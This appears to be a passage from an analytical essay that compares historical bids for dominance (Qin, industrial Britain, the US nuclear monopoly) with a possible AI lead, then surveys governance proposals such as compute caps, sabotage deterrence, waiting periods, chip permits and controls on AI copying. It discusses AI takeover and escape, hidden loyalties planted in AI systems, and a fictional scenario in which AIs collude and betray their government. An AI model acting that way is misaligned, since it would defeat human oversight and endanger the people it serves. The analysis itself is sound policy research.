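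Qin also worked to divide its opponents. In 312 BCE it promised the state of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon an alliance with Qi. Chu abandoned the alliance but received only six *li*. By 257 BCE Qin held about half of all the territory, and its six rivals together could no longer match its strength. Even so, an alliance under a single commander defeated it ten years later. Qin then bribed officials in the commander's home state to spread a rumour that he wanted the throne. His king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. Qin conquered the six states one at a time between 230 and 221 BCE.

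Rule by a single state proved far more durable in China than the Qin dynasty, which first achieved it. The Qin collapsed in 206 BCE, after the First Emperor's demands for taxes, labour and soldiers had driven his subjects to revolt. But the Han dynasty rebuilt the empire on the Qin administrative system, and later dynasties did the same after periods of division.

### Why Europe stayed divided

European states formed coalitions against the strongest power, but Hui argues that the would-be conquerors were also unusually weak. The kings of France and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous interest rates and sold public offices. When the money ran out, their armies mutinied, and many wars ended with little changed.

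Napoleon came much closer to dominating Europe because revolutionary France had conscription and a reformed tax system. Yet when he assembled 600,000 men to invade Russia in 1812, his allies supplied half of them, and several later turned on him. Qin had raised an army of the same size against Chu entirely from its own population.

Geography offers another explanation. Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, simulated the growth of states on a map of hexagonal cells, with chance affecting when wars broke out and who won them. In the simulations, China tended to unify and Europe to stay divided. The position of the mountains was enough by itself to produce this difference. So was the location of good farmland, because northern China has a single dominant fertile plain and Europe does not.

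Hui doubts that geography matters so much, since mountains and large rivers also separated the Chinese states. But the two explanations are compatible, because geography could have made it likely that some state would unify China, while reforms and ruthlessness explain why that state was Qin.

Both explanations weaken the comparison with AI. If Europe's balance depended on incompetent conquerors and high mountains, it is weak evidence of how stable a population of capable AIs would be, since they could reach one another's networks from anywhere.

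### Industrial Britain

Coalitions also depend on what the leading state seems to want. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that European states often allied against a dominant land power but much less often against the leading sea power. When power at sea was more concentrated, coalitions against the leading sea power were fewer and smaller, and states allied with it more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking land from other great powers. An AI company that sells useful services to everyone may likewise gain customers and provoke less opposition than an invading army would.

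Britain was the leading sea power when it became the first country to industrialise. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that its share of the world's manufacturing rose from about 2% in 1750 to 20% in 1860, when it had roughly 2% of the world's people. Industry also gave Britain armed steamships, which could travel up Chinese rivers against wind and current in the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842. The Chinese navy had nothing comparable. By 1920, Britain ruled about a quarter of the world's land and people.

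This dominance extended mainly over places without modern industry. Britain never controlled France, Germany or the United States, which were only decades behind it. It tried to keep its methods at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. But Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and helped build similar machines there from memory.

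Some of Britain's imitators had more people and resources than it did. By 1913, on Bairoch's figures, the United States made 32% of the world's manufactured goods, Germany 15% and Britain 14%. Slow growth also kept Britain's lead small. An economy growing by 2% a year produces only about 50% more than one that follows the same path 20 years behind.

Britain's empire outlasted its industrial lead by several decades. Around 1900, some 1,000 senior civil servants, most of them British, governed nearly 300 million people in India. They could do this only because Indians served as soldiers, police and clerks. Two world wars then drained Britain's finances while independence movements grew. The political scientist Robert Jackson, cited by Kaufman and colleagues, argues that nationalism and growing international support for self-determination brought down the European colonial empires.

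### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It did not use this monopoly to stop a nuclear rival from emerging.

One reason is that the monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, the year before the monopoly ended. It also had few aircraft that could carry them. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or prevent its army from advancing into Western Europe.

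Politics also held the government back. The American armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million within two years, and few voters wanted to attack a country that had just been an ally. A few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, favoured threatening war to force the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons. In 1946 the government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have established such control through the United Nations. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working.

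American officials also thought they had more time. In the summer of 1949, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Spies had helped the Soviets build one sooner. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had given them details of the plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet weapon closely copied.

The United States kept a large lead in nuclear weapons after its monopoly ended. In 1955 it had more than 2,000 and the Soviet Union had about 200. But this lead did not allow it to dictate terms, since even a few Soviet bombs that survived an American attack could have destroyed American or allied cities. Some proposals for AI rely on similar deterrence.

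This is good evidence that a government can hold a frightening technological lead for four years without using it to take control, but weaker evidence that an AI leader would do the same. Unlike a bomb, a leading AI might be able to design a better version of itself, govern a defeated country and disable a rival's laboratory without killing anyone. Quiet sabotage would also meet much less political resistance than the destruction of 70 cities.

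### What AI would change

**Rapid change** favours the leader. Qin took 135 years to get from its first reforms to unification, so its rivals had several generations to notice the danger. If AI ability kept doubling every 4.3 months, as METR's time horizon did from 2023, a lead as long as the US nuclear monopoly would mean more than 11 doublings, a factor of over 2,000. Today's main developers are much closer together, and a nine-month lead at the same pace would mean a factor of about four. But governments can take longer than nine months to negotiate an alliance, and a leader whose progress accelerated could be too far ahead to catch before they finished.

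**Governing conquered territory** would probably become easier too. Britain needed the cooperation of the people it ruled, and Qin's demands on its subjects led to revolt. AI officials and soldiers that reliably obeyed would make rulers much less dependent on their subjects. Hui also notes that centralised administrations are easier to take over whole, which is how Qin turned defeated states into its own prefectures. By the same logic, a country that ran its public services through a single AI system might be easier to seize than one with many separate human offices.

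**Imitation** makes lasting dominance harder. Followers can catch up through distillation, hiring or theft faster than countries could build a cotton industry. An AI company can also adopt a new training method without first defeating a landed nobility, as some reforming states had to. But knowledge alone may not be enough. Qin's rivals had pioneered many of its reforms, but by the time they saw the danger, most of them had lost the land and people they needed to compete. A developer cut off from advanced chips could similarly understand the leader's methods well but be unable to use them.

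**Information about rivals** has an effect that is harder to judge. An American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test within a week, but an AI company can train and use a much better model internally without leaving such a trace. This would help a leader by making it harder for a coalition to form in time. Poor information can also hurt the leader, as it did when the United States overestimated how long its monopoly would last. On balance, secrecy probably makes dominance easier, because a leader knows its own progress and its rivals have to guess. AI might also make it easier to divide a coalition. Qin did this by bribing officials, and a leader with advanced AI could do it through a hidden loyalty in the AI systems that a rival government relied on.

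### Where the comparison breaks down

The evidence is a small, non-random set of cases, and the nuclear monopoly happened only once. No state has ever ruled the whole world, so history contains no example of a global singleton. Coalitions may be only part of the reason. For most of history, an order took weeks or months to cross a large empire, which would have made the world very hard to govern from one place.

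All the rulers in these cases were human. The First Emperor's death gave rebels their opportunity, but an AI ruler would not die of old age. History may therefore understate how long an AI could stay in power. It may also understate how large a lead an AI could build, since the world economy has never doubled in less than a decade.

Historical conquerors also needed people. Qin slaughtered defeated soldiers so that its enemies could not recover, but it kept the farmers who paid its taxes and filled its armies. The British Empire depended on Indian troops and colonial labour. An AI with automated factories and weapons would not need workers or soldiers, so even a long record of people surviving conquest is weak evidence that they would survive conquest by such an AI.

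## Proposals for engineering the outcome

People who hope to influence the outcome of the AI race want to act before one competitor has won. Some want to keep several powers in the race, while others want a single authority that answers to many governments. There are also proposals to slow development and to control which AI systems get copied.

### Spreading and capping compute

Governments can limit a company's share of the world's compute to make it harder for that company to pull ahead. They could block mergers between large chip owners, or fund computing time for people who can't afford it, as the US National AI Research Resource has done for researchers since 2024. Borrowed chips offer little protection in a crisis, though, because the owner can take them back. Spreading compute also gives more people the means to build a dangerous AI.

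Another approach is to cap the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for this research and 19% to serve customers. They would cap the research at 15% and have companies move the freed compute to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capability by a year, but they doubt that the extra year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

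A cap on the percentage of chips each company can use for research slows companies down without closing the gaps between them. If one company has two million chips and another has one million, a 15% cap leaves them with 300,000 and 150,000 for research, so the larger company still has twice as many. A limit of 150,000 research chips per company would give them equal numbers, but the larger company would have more reason to oppose it.

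Someone would also have to check that companies obey limits on AI research. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly all such limits need audited reports of how companies use their compute, even if the limits don't mention compute. For example, a company banned from using its newest model for research could still do so in a data centre that auditors don't know about. In November 2026, such audits were still a proposal.

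### Defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as secure software and air filters that slow the spread of disease. If attacks rarely succeed, nobody can conquer everyone else, and people have less need for a powerful central authority to protect them. In the lag-attack-defence model, these technologies would shorten defence time.

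Very strong defences are possible in some areas. The engineers who built seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system, proved mathematically that its code does what its specification requires. In an American military test, expert hackers who already controlled one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer could not get past seL4 to the flight controls.

But a proof covers only what the specification describes, and an attacker might bribe an engineer or damage the hardware instead. Physical defences also take a long time to install. A new virus can spread around the world in weeks, while fitting air filters in most public buildings would take years. Companies earn little by protecting strangers, so governments would probably have to pay for much of this work.

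### Threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter one another from seeking sole dominance. If one state tried, the others would sabotage its AI project, first with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, with physical attacks on its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think states are already in roughly this position, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. To make this position more stable, they suggest that states agree on which actions would provoke which response, and build data centres far from cities.

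Deterrence depends on rivals discovering the project in time. Suppose they have a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret project. If the project needs six months to gain a decisive advantage, they have a 74% chance of discovering it first, but if it needs only two months, the chance falls to 36%. A fast takeoff would therefore weaken deterrence.

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the research organisation RAND, questions how well the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. *Refining MAIM* (Abecassis, 2025) argues that deterrence needs clearer limits that take effect earlier. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but a company can gradually move from using AI as a research assistant to letting it run the research, all on chips it already owns. Bombing a data centre would also leave backup copies of the model intact and could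 start a war between nuclear powers.

Deterrence can have some effect without exact limits, because a government may hold back when it doesn't know what its rivals would tolerate. But the leading government can use sabotage too. If it has the best tools for cyberattack, it could quietly hold its rivals back, and sabotage would then help end the balance it was meant to preserve.

### Keeping a few people from seizing power

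A balance between countries would not stop someone from taking over one of them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who described how a small group might use AI to stage a coup, recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, even when ordered to by the head of the company or the government. They also want auditors to search models for secret loyalties. Finally, they recommend giving several bodies that can check one another access to the most capable systems, so that a legislature or court would not have much weaker AI than a president.

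Some outside oversight already exists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic, which he runs, has begun working with embedded evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

These measures work better against a rogue company executive than against a government. A president who wanted to use AI to stay in power could dismiss the auditors or claim that an emergency required secrecy. Refusals built into a model also fail if someone with access to its weights trains them away. A rule that no single official can both order and approve a change to a military AI would therefore help.

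### One accountable authority

Some people want to replace the race with a single project under shared control. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed giving one international body the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would share the benefits and ban such work everywhere else. The United States and China would have to join, as would the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines.

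Countries have shared control of an important technology before. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) discusses Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. The United States started with a majority of the votes and later accepted a smaller share. This precedent is encouraging, but the satellite network gave its largest member no way to disarm the others, so the smaller members risked much less than they would in a joint AI project.

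A joint project is most attractive while nobody knows who would win the race. When two governments each have an even chance of winning everything, a guaranteed half is worth the same on average and removes the risk of total defeat. If one later becomes 90% likely to win, it has much less reason to accept half.

Members would also need to know quickly if one of them was secretly running a second project. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* points out that the first foreign inspections of the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme came two years after a defector disclosed it. In a fast takeoff, a delay of even a few months could be too long. The essay adds that states willing to restrict their employees' movements and communications around the clock can run secret projects more easily, so a secret race favours governments that care less about freedom.

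### A treaty that AI enforces

AI could make a treaty much harder to break. In *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, American and Chinese AIs together design a new system, Consensus-1, to enforce an agreement between the two countries. Consensus-1 then replaces each side's earlier systems. If both governments could verify what such a system would do, neither would have to trust the other to keep its word.

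Nobody can currently verify an advanced AI's aims that well. In the story, the AIs that negotiate the treaty also make their own deal, and the Chinese government's AI betrays the government. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* therefore classes the more hopeful of the story's two endings as domination by one nation. Governments could reduce this danger by having their own engineers build the enforcing system from simpler AIs that both sides had studied for years, but that system might be too weak to police the newest AIs.

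If no country could leave a treaty enforced by an AI, the treaty would be a singleton, and its members would have to agree in advance on how people could correct the AI. If changes needed everyone's consent, a mistake could become permanent. If a majority could change the rules, it could use the AI against the minority.

### Waiting before using new models

Several proposals from November 2026 aim to slow the jump in AI capability. Amodei set out principles for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would impose a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. When a company built a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using that model to improve later ones.

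Whether a waiting period preserves a balance of power depends on who has to wait. Suppose each new model takes four months to build with the help of the previous one, and the follower is three months behind the leader. The table shows when each model would be ready under a two-month waiting period.

| Model | Leader, who must wait | Follower, if it must wait too | Follower, if it is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
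| First | Month 0 | Month 3 | Month 3 |
| Second | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 7 |
| Third | Month 12 | Month 15 | Month 11 |
| Fourth | Month 18 | Month 21 | Month 15 |

The lag stays at three months if both must wait, but if only the leader must wait, it shrinks to one month at the second model, and the follower is ahead by the third.

In the basic lag-attack-defence model, a waiting period that binds everyone does not change who wins, because the lag, attack time and defence time all stay the same. It does make the lag less valuable in other ways. A three-month lag falls from three quarters of the time it takes to build a model to half. People also get more time to fix security flaws and test each system before the next arrives.

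Who has to wait could depend on the law's wording. If the law covers only models more capable than any before them, it slows down only the leader, because a follower that reproduces the leader's last model is exempt. If it covers every model above a fixed level of ability, followers must also wait once they reach that level.

The table assumes that all research stops during the wait, but companies could continue it with people and older models, so the real delay would be smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

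Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it is also delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would delay those two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if Anthropic kept to it throughout the takeoff. The postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues. Both measures bind only Anthropic, so their immediate effect is to help its competitors catch up.

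### Limits on ability

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, with developers showing at each threshold that their safeguards are adequate. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Altman and Brockman, who run OpenAI, also argue that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

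A real ceiling could do more than a waiting period to close the gap between rivals. Suppose the leader reaches the limit in January, the follower reaches it in April, and the limit rises in July. Both then start the next stage from the same point. The leader could still pull ahead quickly if it had spent those six months preparing improvements it wasn't yet allowed to use.

The limit also needs a good measure. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. If *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>*N*</sub> are the probabilities a model gave to the *N* words (or parts of words) that actually came next, its perplexity is

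(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>.

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Perplexity is a precise measure, but further training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its AI grew far more powerful.

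Showing that safeguards are good enough may be harder still. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contested judgements while under pressure to let progress continue, and might approve dangerous systems. A company's discoveries could also leak to less careful developers before it deployed anything.

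AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a simpler rule that would temporarily stop companies from improving frontier models. Regulators could enforce this pause by making companies spend all their compute on running existing models. Compliance would be easier to check than a safety argument. Amodei, however, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

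### Bills and talks

Congress has three serious bills to consider. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use or release.

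A company could cause a sudden jump in capabilities by keeping its best model private and using it for research, and a rule that applied only to releases would not cover this. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If AI's time horizon kept doubling every 4.3 months, it would grow about 18-fold in that time. Emergency orders could cover part of the delay, but they would also let one official decide which company may move ahead, and a corrupt government could use that power to favour an ally.

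An American law would slow American companies without directly slowing Chinese ones. The best Chinese open-weight model was recently six to seven months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks. If China's progress continued unchanged, a delay of three and a half to five months would use up at least half of that lead. But Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so they would probably slow down somewhat too.

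In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because its main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI does more of the work, more chips mean more researchers, more experiments and more workers across the economy. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States can't. This concern is serious because China has slightly more AI compute than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, so a Chinese project that used all of the country's chips could match the largest American developer.

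Lifland thinks making the risks very small would probably require an international deal, because it would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. Diplomacy is still at an early stage. Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't limit what they build or let either inspect the other's data centres.

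### Deciding which AIs get copied

Biologists who worry about evolving AI propose regulating its reproduction. In an early version of the idea, *Robot Evolution* (2021) suggested that physical robots should reproduce only in a central facility, where people could limit their numbers, test each new design and shut everything down with a "kill switch". Software is harder to confine, because anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can make a copy.

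In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose controls on replication and want regulators to treat variants of a model as genetic material. Rana and Singh recommend ancestry records that would cover a system's instructions, memory, tools and training rewards as well as the model itself. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its issuer could revoke, and would have to pass shutdown tests its developers had specified in advance. If cloud companies refused to host unsigned systems, an escaped AI would have fewer places to run.

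Developers of closed models already control most copying of their models, so they could adopt such rules fairly easily. Open-weight models are much harder to cover, since their developers can't recall them once released. Criminals would ignore the rules, and a cloud company that enforced them could lose customers to one that didn't.

Governments can also influence which systems spread without having to license each copy. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. An agent that earned its owner an extra $1 million but caused $2 million in damages would then not be worth copying, if victims could trace the harm. Lo and Zhao find that good behaviour established through control may erode when the control ends, so any such incentive has to last.

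### How much authority is enough

A proposal from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research calls for complete human control of AI reproduction, because imperfect control favours the lineages that evade it. But an authority that could stop unlicensed copying on every computer in the world would be close to a singleton. It would have to inspect private data centres and overrule governments that refused. People who adopted this plan to avoid rule by an AI might create a human institution that nobody could remove.

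Complete control may not be necessary. Suppose unlicensed systems use 1% of the world's AI compute and double in number each year, while licensed systems grow by 50%. Without enforcement, the two groups would be equal in size after about 16 years. If authorities removed more than a quarter of the unlicensed systems each year, the unlicensed share would shrink. The systems best at evading removal would still make up a growing part of that share, so enforcement would have to keep improving, but several countries could share that work without a world government.

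This works only if a small unlicensed population can do only limited damage. The case for near-total authority therefore depends more on how much harm a single AI can do than on evolution, and better defences weaken that case.

The authority could also have narrower powers than a government. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin suggested fitting large-scale AI chips with a component that lets them run only if three international bodies all sign a weekly permit. The permit would cover every chip at once, so the bodies could not shut down one country's chips and spare another's. Buterin wanted to make it possible to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

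This design lets the authority stop AI but not use it. However, any one of the three bodies could halt every chip by refusing to sign. A country that had secretly built a large stock of chips without the component could switch off its rivals' chips by capturing only one body, and keep its own AI running. A majority rule would prevent that but make a needed pause harder to start.

### Barriers that stop good AIs too

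Most of these measures would hold back an aligned AI that tried to remove dangerous rivals as well as a misaligned one that tried to take over. Inspections, limits on compute and the threat of sabotage would all do this, as would network security.

Suppose the leading AI would certainly win without barriers, and that its victory would be safe for people if it was aligned and disastrous otherwise. Let *a* be the chance that it is aligned and *b* the chance that people stay safe among many rival AIs. Barriers improve people's odds if *b* is greater than *a*. Even a dangerous balance of power could therefore be the better choice if *a* is 10%, but the balance would have to be very safe if *a* is 90%.

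People would have to choose before they knew who would be in the lead or whether the leading AI was aligned. An AI that faithfully served a would-be dictator would also be bad for everyone else if it won, which lowers *a*. Present methods give little reason to put *a* near 90%, so barriers seem the better choice for now. That could change if researchers learned to verify an AI's aims and the public had real control over its owner.

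Laws could reduce the conflict by giving trustworthy AIs a legitimate way to act. If courts could order a dangerous system's signature revoked, an aligned AI could gather the evidence without breaking into anyone's network. This wouldn't stop unregistered systems, and it would make the revocation keys a tempting target, since a thief could use them to disable every registered rival at once. Dividing each key between several countries would make the keys harder to steal, but it would also slow a justified shutdown.

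### What has to happen before a jump

Many of these measures rely on physical conditions that AI could change. The table shows what each would need in place before a jump in capability and what could undermine it afterwards.

| Measure | Needed before a jump | What could undermine it later |
|---|---|---|
| Controls built into chips | Agreement from the few companies that make advanced chips | New chip factories outside the agreement |
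| Audits of compute | A reliable count of large data centres | Methods that need far fewer chips |
| Threatened sabotage | Data centres that rivals can find and damage | A leader that can block or survive attacks |
| Defensive technology | Repairs and protective equipment already in use | New kinds of attack |
| Joint project | Agreement while no country is sure of winning | A member that no longer needs the others |
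| Controls on copying | Signed systems and cooperative cloud companies | AIs with their own hardware |
| Protection against coups | Several bodies with access to the best AI | Emergency rule or hidden loyalties |

Chip controls would take years to matter, so they would do little about a jump in 2027. If the world's AI compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year and every new chip had controls from today, the controls would cover 60% of compute after one year and about 94% after three. The chips without controls would still provide as much AI compute as the whole world has today, which is more than enough to train today's best models.

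Waiting periods and limits on research are available sooner, but they work only while courts and inspectors can enforce them. A company or government with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore these rules, and threats of sabotage would fail at about the same point. All three measures can therefore help only before then, by delaying a jump or keeping rivals close together as it begins.

Defences already in place are more likely to survive, and so is control that rivals have physically divided among themselves. If three countries each hold a third of the chips for a joint project, none has to trust a promise to share. The arrangement lasts only while each country can protect its third and the project can't run without all three.

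*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* notes that governments have leverage over frontier AI because its compute depends on a very specific supply chain, and that political will may change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world. Governments are likely to have the most leverage before a jump, but political will is likely to peak only afterward. They could prepare by building the means of inspection and shutdown now and agreeing in advance on what would trigger their use.
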